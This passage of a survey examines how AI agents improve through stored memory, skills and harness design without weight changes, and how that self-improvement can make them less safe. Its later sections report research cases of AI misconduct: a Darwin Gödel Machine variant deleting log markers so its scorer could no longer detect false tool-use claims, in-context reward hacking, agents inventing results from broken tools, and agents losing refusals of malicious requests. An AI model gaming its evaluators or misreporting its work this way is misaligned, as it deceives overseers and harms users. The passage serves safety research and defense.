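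Developers need to know both the gain from stored state and the final score, because the gain can grow while the agent gets worse. When Xue and colleagues made the Hermes agent consult its memory before answering, its score with stored state fell from 66% to 55%. The gain still rose from 13 to 17 points, because the score without stored state fell further.

PAST-Bench gives more encouraging results than EvoPathBench on replacing outdated information. Stored state raised the Hermes agent's scores by between 12 and 36 points on tasks that required a corrected fact or rule. The results probably differ because a user in PAST-Bench states the new rule outright, while a trading agent in EvoPathBench has to infer it from its own results.

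Hermes could still mishandle a correction by leaving the old note next to the new one. Xue and colleagues made five changes to it, including one that showed later sessions only the current value. The gain on these tasks with MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 12 to 24 points, though results varied more between runs.

*EvoArena* (2026) supports keeping a record of what changed. It tests agents in workflows, software and social settings that change over time, and reports that existing agents struggle with these changes. Its proposed memory, EvoMem, made agents more robust by storing each change as a patch, so the agent can see both what used to be true and what is true now. An agent can easily combine the two approaches by keeping the old value in its records and reading only the current one when it acts.

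### When the date format changes

Suppose the company updates its accounting program, which now requires dates as day/month/year. If the next claim is for a taxi on 25 November 2026, the correct entry is 25/11/2026 instead of the old 2026-11-25.

An agent that stores nothing now has an advantage, because it always guesses day/month/year first and its claim goes through at once. Every agent that learned the old rule enters 2026-11-25 and gets the message "invalid date". It finds the new format by trial and error and files the claim, but what it does the next day depends on its memory.

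| What the agent keeps | After the taxi claim | On later claims |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Adds one new case to 60 old ones | A search for the five closest cases mostly finds old ones, so the mistake continues for weeks |
| Notes that it never deletes | Adds the new format below the old one | Both notes match the task, and the agent has to guess |
| A rule that one contrary case can replace | Replaces the rule | The next claim goes through |
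| A rule that needs two contrary cases | Keeps the old rule for now | One more rejection, then claims go through |
| A script that formats the date | Types this date by hand and leaves the script alone | Each claim fails once until the agent edits the script |
| A skill with an acceptance test | Proposes an edit, which fails on stored claims that expect the old format | The old skill stays, and each claim fails once |

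Replacing the rule after one case works best here, but it would also discard a correct rule if the program had a temporary fault. Waiting for a second case results in one rejected entry but gives some protection against that mistake.

A memory that ranks notes by their overall success rate can also keep recommending a note that no longer works. If the old note helps on 200 claims and then fails on ten, its overall success rate is still 95%, although its rate over the last ten uses is zero.

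If the note includes the program's version, as notes in a shared store should, the agent can check the rule whenever the version changes. The acceptance test also needs an update. The old claims are still useful examples, but the developer should run them in a test copy of the new program instead of comparing them with the old entries.

The agent should also check the preview before it changes the rule. If the taxi ride had been on 5 November, the agent might have tried 11/05/2026, which the program would have accepted as 11 May. The agent would then have replaced an outdated rule, which at least produced an error message, with one that would often enter the wrong date without any error message.

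## New ability, or better use of what the model already had

Stored state helps most when a task depends on a fact the model lacks. So an agent that improves with fixed weights may have gained something new, or may only be making better use of what the model could already do.

Elicitation means drawing out an ability that the model's weights already support. For example, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its exam score by 15 points without telling it anything about the exam. Acquisition means gaining an ability that no general prompt could have drawn out. As a rough test, a success counts as elicitation if advice from someone who knew nothing about the particular task could have produced it.

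### Whether fixed weights rule out acquisition

Some people hold that an agent with fixed weights can never acquire anything. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's abilities depend entirely on its weights, which determine how it responds to every possible input.
2. None of the four mechanisms changes the weights.
3. The model would therefore have responded the same way on its first day if it had received the same inputs.
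4. So any improvement comes from better inputs, which only draw out what the model could already do.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* starts from a similar premise, describing a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its weights and learning as a change in them. The first three steps of the argument are sound, but the fourth depends on what counts as an ability the model already has. If any input may be used to elicit an ability, a model that can copy text already "has" every fact that anyone could write in its prompt, including next week's exchange rates, so the conclusion is true but uninformative. If inputs that contain facts about the task don't count, the conclusion is false, because an agent's notes can contain such facts.

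Although the model itself gains nothing, the agent's scaffold can still change, so the agent can store facts and procedures that the model could not have known.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, give a mathematical version of this reply. For a question X, an answer Y and a retrieved record ε, the information that the record adds is:

I(Y; ε | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, ε)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, so a useful record is one that reduces it. The formula relates the record to the question but doesn't account for what the weights already contain. A reminder of a theorem the model already knows could therefore also reduce H. The method raised accuracy on competition maths from 40% to 63% with fixed weights, and much of that gain could have come from such reminders.

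Tasks that a model can't solve well from general knowledge give better evidence that an agent has gained a new ability. *Continual Learning Bench*, the source of Anthropic's database questions, builds its tasks around hidden patterns, such as an opponent's strategy or the layout of a codebase. An agent can discover these patterns only by keeping information between tasks. Current agents often failed to reuse what they had found, and keeping earlier work in the context window worked better than dedicated memory systems.

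### Three cases

With a perfect critic, ten attempts can raise a 20% chance of success to about 89%. The retries draw out a success that the model could already produce one time in five. Its first attempt at the next problem still has a 20% chance. Saving the answer would let the agent repeat this success but would not improve its odds on a different problem.

Suppose an agent must enter a date in an undocumented format. Four formats seem equally likely, and nothing on the screen shows which is right. No general advice can raise the agent's chance of getting the first entry right above 25%. With a note giving the correct format, the agent gets it right every time. The agent has acquired a fact, but the model is no better at writing dates than before.

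Suppose the agent needs a program of 20 functions to check a year of claims, and writes each function correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, a program written in one go works 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the agent instead tests each function, rewrites the ones that fail and stores the ones that pass, and the tests are reliable, then the program can fail only because of how the functions are put together.

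With 20 functions this looks like elicitation, because the model would sometimes have written the whole program anyway. With 200, it would write the whole program in one attempt only about once in 28,500 tries, so it is hard to argue that it already had the ability. Whether the ability is new can also depend on which agent uses the parts. Voyager could usually recreate its Minecraft programs without its library, whereas the weaker AutoGPT succeeded only with the library.

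### Skills compared with fine-tuning

If new ability required a change in weights, fine-tuning on a body of experience should do things that notes from the same experience cannot. Lin and colleagues tested this with EvoPathBench, their trading benchmark. They gave three other models the skills Qwen3.8-Max had learned, without changing the models' weights, and separately fine-tuned the same models on Qwen3.8-Max's traces. The table shows gains over each original model.

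| Model receiving the experience | SkillBoost's skills | SkillOpt's skills | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.96 | 0.46 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On the largest model, SkillBoost's written skills worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, and the gap of 0.23 points is small enough to be due to chance. SkillOpt's skills produced only about a fifth of that gain. The smaller models gained so little from any method that their results don't show which method is better. The benchmark's designers also developed SkillBoost, so an independent repeat would be useful.

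### Memory and weights on unfamiliar puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Its benchmark uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. An agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with a new grid each time. It loses one point for each wrong answer and each example it asks to see, and the full 16 if it fails a puzzle.

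The researchers then freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles with the same rules and 100 with unfamiliar ones. They compare its costs with those of a copy that forgets everything before each puzzle:

share saved = (cost of the forgetful copy − cost of the learning agent) / cost of the forgetful copy

The agent gets 0 if it learned nothing useful and 1 if it solves every puzzle without paying for anything. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model:

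| What the agent keeps between puzzles | Share saved, familiar rules | Share saved, unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, with the harness's standard instructions | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Examples it has already paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| One tested program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Changed weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

A program for one rule was very useful when that rule came up again, but only training clearly helped with new rules. The training method taught the small model to imitate what a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, would have done at each point the small model reached.

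Fine-tuning can also bring out ability a model already has. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the harness before training and 47 to 52 afterwards. But the untrained model solved 31 in a simpler setup without the harness's tools. So part of the gain came from the model learning to use the harness without losing ability it already had. The further rise from 31 to about 50 is better evidence of new ability.

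The stronger teacher does not fully explain why training did better than notes. In another test, GLM wrote Qwen's notes and programs, and both models received expert guidance on how to store and reuse them. Qwen then saved 0.34 on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones.

Text may still be able to produce a general skill despite these results. A library of 160 basic functions can express all 400 rules in the benchmark's training set, but the agents stored only whole programs, descriptions of single rules or general advice, not reusable parts like these functions. Lenton and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of transfer to these particular methods.

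*ArcMemo* (2025) stores more abstract ideas from solved puzzles. Adding new ones during the test raised its score from 67.7% to 70.0% when the model had two retries, but lowered it from 56.7% to 56.0% when it had none. These changes are about the size of the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that stored ideas transfer.

The study also used mostly small models and the easiest of the three ARC benchmarks. Its score leaves out the computation used for training. Lenton works for Unify, which builds agent systems, and the paper reports poor results for three harnesses from other developers. But the researchers released their code and run records, so others can check the results.

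Those harnesses did much better with clearer instructions. With GPT-6 Luna as the base model, none of them saved a measurable amount on either test under its standard instructions. When the researchers told the agents to write a program for each rule, test it, store it and reuse it, they saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar rules. The agents could already learn this way but had to be told to, and the programs they then stored were new.

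### Moving experience into the weights

Notes and training can also work together. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, begin with stored experience and gradually move some of it into the weights, which takes their system beyond the four mechanisms. It works in four steps:

1. The agent stores traces of its own work and of a stronger model's demonstrations, sorted by skill.
2. Training on these traces produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original model.
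3. For each skill, the system tests the new model without stored records against the original model with them.
4. If the new model does about as well or better, and gets more than half of the test examples right, the system archives that skill's records and the agent stops retrieving them. Otherwise the records remain available.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions scored with partial credit.

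| Agent | ALFWorld | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 57.0% | 37.8% |
| Stored records, original weights | 82.1% | 50.6% |
| New weights, no stored records | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| ENGRAM | 90.3% | 53.7% |

Stored records alone produced at least three-quarters of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, although the standard agents used for comparison may have differed in other ways too. Training added a further gain, but the trained model still did better with some records than with none.

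In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the system archived 331 of 600 records, and the score fell by 0.2 points, which could be chance. When the researchers removed nearly all the records straight after training, the score fell by 4.3 points. Training on a record therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will perform as well without it.

### Inspection, reversal, cost and capacity

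Even where notes and training produce similar scores, they leave the developer with different kinds of system to maintain.

| | Stored text and code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A person can read each entry, though a large store takes time | A person can test the model's behaviour but can't read off what it learned |
| Reversal | Delete one entry or restore an earlier version | Return to earlier weights, which also loses other lessons learned since then |
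| Cost | Cheap to add, but the agent reads it each time | Training costs more at first, but the agent needs less text later |
| Capacity | Storage is cheap, but the context window limits what the agent can use at once | Knowledge takes no space in the context window, but new training can damage old abilities |

Lorica also concludes that external memory is easier to inspect, correct and roll back, while training may build more general skills. Yang and colleagues warn that removing a record from retrieval does not erase what the model learned from it. For example, an expense agent trained on an employee's bank details may still retain them after the stored note is deleted.

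The cost depends on how often the agent uses what it has learned. Cai and colleagues report that they built and tested an agent with stored experience for less than $100. If 50 expense agents each used a 1,200-token skill for two claims a week, they would read about six million more tokens a year. Training could remove the need to read the skill, but each change in the claims procedure might require more training. On ALFWorld, ENGRAM used 42.8% fewer input tokens than the agent with stored records and fixed weights, though each task took about 22 seconds longer.

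An agent can also lose abilities even when its weights are fixed. In Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench*, adding tools, skills and specialist agents sometimes made an agent fail tasks it had solved before. The largest loss on the benchmark's measure of retained performance was 34.7%.

### The same model in two harnesses

A harness can make a large difference to a model's performance without containing any information about the task. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

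| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores still differ by almost 36 points, and the higher-scoring run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the other. Neither harness gave the model the rules of the games, so this is a case of elicitation. Astra could learn the games, but the standard harness made it harder to build on its earlier reasoning.

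OpenAI had found a smaller effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with similar settings. The standard harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support this explanation.

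A harness can also contain knowledge of a particular game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The designers had supplied a strategy that the agent could use only in the familiar game.

Comparing models using scores from different harnesses can therefore be badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

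### What tests before release can miss

Developers usually test a model before users have added their own memory and skills, so users' agents may be able to do more than the test shows. A low score in a basic harness is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Evaluators can find some of the ability that such tests miss by trying several strong harnesses, including the provider's own, and letting the agent practise first.

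Acquisition is harder to test for in advance, because the relevant facts may not exist yet. If a company installs a new accounting program a month after its expense agent is released, no prompt before release could have shown that the agent would enter every date in that program correctly. Evaluators can approximate such a test by giving the model material that users might add, such as a manual, skills written by an expert or notes from a stronger model. The gains from human-written skills in SkillsBench suggest that such material could make a large difference to performance.

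This problem would grow if agents learned more of their work after release. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the view that models may not need weight updates if their context windows can eventually hold something like an employee's first six months of experience. A test on the first day would then reveal little about what the agent could do after those six months.

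Added tools and skills sometimes make agents worse, so test results should identify the harness and the stored state as well as the model. A company that gives its expense agent a new skill library should test the agent again on held-out claims, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

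## How self-improvement makes agents less safe

Testing an agent on held-out claims shows whether its new skills help it file claims, but not whether it has also become more willing to do something it should refuse. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of problem misevolution, which they define as self-improvement that goes in a direction nobody intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

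Misevolution doesn't require an attacker, although one who plants a false note in a shared store can do similar damage. Even when users ask only for ordinary work, an agent can collect notes, skills or code that make it less safe. It may learn to satisfy a flawed critic, become less cautious because of its stored successes, or reuse faulty code it wrote for an earlier task.

### Learning to satisfy the critic

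Suppose a company scores its expense agent by the share of claims that the accounting program accepts. An employee loses a receipt, the agent attaches a blank page instead, and the program accepts the claim. The log records a success, and the agent may store the lesson "if a receipt is missing, attach any file". If it follows that lesson, its score rises, but the company pays claims that nobody can check.

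Reward hacking is raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. In reinforcement learning, training builds the shortcut into the model's weights, but a model whose weights don't change can also find one if it sees which of its past outputs scored well. Pan, Jones and colleagues described this in 2024 in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Their agent revised Twitter posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became both more engaging and more toxic. The models they tested are now old, but the same problem can arise in any agent that has a score and a record of what raised it.

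The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a more direct case, involving the programming agent that edits its own code. Its developers wanted a version that no longer falsely claimed to have used tools, and their scoring program used markers in the log to detect such claims. One version removed the markers and scored well, although the problem remained, because the program could no longer detect it.

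Shao and colleagues tested how easily a record of past ratings leads to such shortcuts. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In the medical cases, advice to go to the emergency room had received poor ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, reasoning that the poor ratings probably came from patients who had no emergency.

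Seven models given misleading histories as memory acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The rate varied widely between models. In one published run, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the result shows how models respond to a misleading record but not how often agents build one.

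In a smaller test, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built its own record over 100 rounds of simulated requests. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A single misleading success can therefore make an agent less safe, although one simulated run is not enough to tell how common this is.

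### Stored successes and the loss of refusals

Even an accurate record of good work can make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it practised on 50 real software repairs for three rounds, and the number it solved rose from 23 to 30. They also tested it on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious programs. It refused 159 of them before practice but only 87 with its strategies in the prompt, and successful attacks rose from one to 33.

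A search for better workflows had a similar effect. AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps an agent follows, raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on short Python tasks from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which wrote three programs and chose one, looked harmless. Choosing the most complete program is sensible for ordinary work, but in a published example it meant selecting a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message saying it had.

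Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with more models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks when the agents used a fixed store of past workflows.

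Longer prompts can also change how a model behaves, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the stored experience with the same amount of text in the agent's general instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that agents carried out on BrowserART, a safety test for web-browsing agents. The agents kept adding to their stored experience as they worked.

| Model | Before | With stored experience | With other text of the same length |
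|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the stored experience must have caused most of the increase. The pattern was the same in the household test, where retrieving more entries made GPT-4o less safe even though each entry was harmless. The agents' safety also kept declining in a longer run of more than 800 steps.

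Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the contents of such a store. A record of completed tasks has many examples of how to proceed and almost none of when to stop. The expense agent's log might contain 300 filed claims and no refusals, because nobody asked the agent to file a false claim.

Stored plans may also make an agent less honest about failure. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks with deliberately broken tools. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 18 tasks without a memory of earlier plans and in 21 with a memory of about 1,300. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the number rose from 19 to 22. This is weak evidence, because the increase was only three tasks for each model.

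### When a harmful procedure becomes a skill

The harm can also come later, when a different user makes a harmless request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a coding agent to add a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. The agent turns it into a skill. Much later, another user asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same script.

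This harm occurs only if the agent writes the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill during a later task, and follows it. To observe each step separately, Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Three harmful tasks alternate with three related harmless ones until the agent has done nine of each. The last three tasks are harmless and take place in a new session, which keeps the skill library but not the files, conversations or running programs.

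They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on MiniMax-M2.7, with five methods of learning skills. They also tested Hermes with its own method, for a total of 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. A second judge, also a language model, counted 14 that did harm. Learning raised success on harmless tasks during the sequence in 15 combinations, but raised compliance with the harmful tasks in 17. A developer who looked only at task success would often have chosen a less safe agent.

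The amount of harm depended heavily on the learning method. Agents using EvoSkill did harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks, while those using SkillOpt did none. Part of EvoSkill's result may be explained by how success was defined, because EvoSkill learns from failures and the experiment counted refusing a harmful task as a failure that needed fixing. But SkillOpt also counted harmful completions as successes, and AutoSkill, which learns from every task whatever the outcome, still led to harm in 14.7% to 29.3% of cases. Correcting the success signal would therefore not be enough to prevent harm.

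This experiment is a borderline case of misevolution because a malicious user gives nine of the 21 tasks, though that user cannot change the skill library and the agent writes the unsafe skill itself. The control without a malicious user is more relevant here. When the researchers replaced the nine harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, or about one task in 75. OpenClaw also did harm in one task out of 75 when it had no skills.

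This result seems to conflict with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents became less safe after harmless work alone, because the two studies ended with different tests. Zhao and colleagues' agents obeyed more of the harmful requests they were given, while Mao and colleagues made only harmless requests, which their agents almost always handled without doing harm. Ordinary experience therefore seems to make an agent easier to misuse, but not dangerous to a user who asks for something harmless.

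A few harmful tasks may be enough to change that. In a further test of two combinations, Mao and colleagues found that harm in the new session rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after the first three harmful tasks, and to 41.3% after all nine. The exact figures are doubtful, because the 16.0% came from agents with an empty library, and agents without skills did almost no harm in the main experiment.

### Faults in stored tools

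An agent that writes its own tools can also do harm when its instructions, lessons and users are all harmless. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first has to unpack an archive (a single file that contains others) and may write a tool to do it. It then has to unpack a second archive, which could contain a file whose name would place it in a protected system folder. A tool that doesn't check where each file will end up works on the first archive but can overwrite a system file on the second.

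Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool was flawed. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so testing the stored code would miss nearly half of the failures.

An agent can also reuse a tool on a job it doesn't suit. In another example, an agent wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

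These results don't show that storing tools made the agents' code worse, because they include no comparison with agents that wrote a new tool each time. Models make such mistakes in ordinary programming too. *Safe by Accident* (2026) tested whether programs written by models can survive a crash without damaging their data. Of the database programs that looked safe, 54% were safe only by accident. An agent that later edits a stored program of this kind has no reason to preserve the feature that happened to make it safe. Storage also spreads faults. If an expense agent writes a new date function for each claim and one in 100 is wrong, it makes about five mistakes in 500 claims. If it writes one function and reuses it, there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of a fault that can affect all 500 claims.

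### More willing or more able

An agent that has improved at its work may do more harm simply because it fails less often. This would be a different problem from a loss of caution. The share of harmful requests that succeed depends on both:

share that succeeds = share the agent attempts × share of attempts that succeed

AFlow's results can be separated this way. Before the search, Qwen2.5-72B attempted 63.7% of the malicious requests and succeeded in 85% of its attempts. Afterwards it attempted 94.4% and succeeded in 88%. If only the number of attempts had changed, successful attacks would have risen from 54.4% to 80.6%, which is about nine-tenths of the actual increase. The agent had therefore mainly become more willing, assuming that the requests it used to refuse were about as hard as the others. SE-Agent's results are even clearer, because it could already refuse 159 of 160 requests,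 and greater ability would not explain why it stopped refusing.

Ability played a larger part in some of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, who examined cases where stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Sometimes the original response was safe because the agent had put its answer in the wrong format, not because it had refused, and the stored examples corrected the format. This correction was the main cause in 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases in the household tests and in at most 17.4% of any model's cases on BrowserART. In the rest, the agent followed a general procedure or a step that was harmless in its original setting, such as lighting a fire.

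Researchers can show that stored state causes a change in safety with the two controls Lin and colleagues used for performance: an agent that never stores anything, and an agent whose stored state has been switched off. Neither control separates willingness from ability, because stored state can increase both. To separate them, a test should count refusals separately from failed attempts and pair each harmful request with a harmless one that takes the same steps. For example, an expense agent could be asked to change an employee's bank details with and without that employee's permission. If it gets better at both, it may only have learned how to use the form. If it used to refuse to make the change without permission and now makes it, it has lost a safeguard.

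### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

SafeEvolve, the safeguard that Mao and colleagues propose, checks skills both before storage and during use:

1. A critic, which is a language model, reads each new skill and its history, rates the risk and marks the unsafe parts.
2. A second component deletes or narrows those parts. It can't add anything.
3. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk rating. Otherwise the original goes into the library with a record of the critic's findings.
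4. When a new task arrives, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk.
5. If a task ends in harm, every skill it retrieved gets a mark, and two marks retire a skill.

A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests each repaired skill on some harmless tasks. If the repair makes the skill much less useful, the system sets the original aside but can restore it later. The researchers compared both versions with SecureClaw, which checks OpenClaw's setup against fixed rules, and ClawKeeper, which adds safety skills and a separate program that monitors the agent. Another control managed skills much as SafeEvolve does but assessed only their usefulness. The table shows results on 150 harmless tasks in new sessions, averaged over two learning methods.

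| Safeguard on OpenClaw | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness checks only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm but lost 12.7 points of useful work. Mao and colleagues emphasise that it lost only 0.4 points during the learning phase, but users would care more about the later loss. SecureClaw looks like the better choice in this test because it completed 29 more tasks than SafeEvolve and allowed harm in only one more, seven instead of six. The usefulness checks also removed most of the harm on average, but their effect depended on the learning method. Harm fell from 28.0% to zero with EvoSkill but rose slightly with AutoSkill, from 14.7% to 16.0%.

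Retiring skills seems to cause most of SafeEvolve's drop in task completion. Without that step it completed 60.7% of tasks instead of 40.7%, and harm rose only from six tasks to eight. Many of the retired skills probably combined a useful procedure with one bad step, or were merely in use when another skill did the damage. None of the safeguards made the agent much better at refusing harmful tasks, and it still complied with them about two-thirds of the time.

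A developer can state the safety requirement for stored code and test whether the code meets it. *Safe by Accident* found that asking for crash safety reduced the share of unsafe programs by 21 percentage points for online models and 14 for local models. The local models also wrote fewer working programs, 72% instead of 77%. Each model also received the same 265 unsafe programs to repair, along with the safety requirement and a report that testing had found a failure. The online models fixed 85% to 98% of them in one attempt. These were ordinary programs rather than an agent's stored tools, but the same test could be run on a tool before it enters the library.

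Adding a reminder when the agent reads its memory takes much less effort. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself, its refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The agent solved 30 of 50 software repairs with or without the reminder. In the cases with misleading ratings, a reminder reduced unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

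An agent can also store its refusals as examples of when to stop. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely prevented the decline in safety, even when the agent had also stored harmful tasks it had carried out. But the agents then refused some harmless requests and completed fewer of them. The expense agent, for example, might reject a real hotel bill that looks unusual because it had stored its refusal of a false one.

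Shao and colleagues also recommend a permanent log of every change, a way to return to an earlier safe version, and human approval for high-stakes actions. They did not measure how well these measures work or what drawbacks they have. Returning to an earlier version removes everything useful the agent has learned since, along with the bad lesson, unless the log lets a developer remove only the bad entry. Someone also has to notice the problem first. Human review can miss a bad step that looks like routine practice, and it delays good lessons too.

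Limits on what an agent may edit are most clearly worthwhile for the parts used to evaluate it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's variant could raise its score by removing the markers because they were in code it could change. If the scoring program had kept its own record of tool use, removing the markers would not have raised the score. The drawback of such limits is that the agent can't fix real faults in the protected parts. This seems minor for the expense agent, which could still revise its procedure for reading receipts but not the rule that a claim needs one.

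### Testing an agent that keeps changing

An agent after months of use differs from the one its developer tested, so tests before release can miss both a loss of caution and new abilities. The simulated customer-service agent was stable for more than 50 rounds, so a test at round 50 would have missed the change that followed.

Regular testing shortens the time in which such a change can do harm. If 50 expense agents share a store and each files two claims a week, a bad lesson could affect 1,300 claims between quarterly tests. It is better to test whenever the stored state changes significantly, as Shao and colleagues recommend, and to run the tests on a frozen copy before the change goes live. The tests also have to be large enough. An agent that acts unsafely on 5% of requests has a 60% chance of passing a ten-request test, and a test needs 59 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at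 least one unsafe action.

The EU AI Act addresses some of these risks. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale.

The Act normally requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under Article 43, however, changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. That rule is harder to apply to an agent that writes its own skills than to a planned update, because a provider can state in advance that the agent will store procedures for filing claims, but not what those procedures will contain. An ordinary expense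 agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the company that uses it would have to decide for itself when to test it again.
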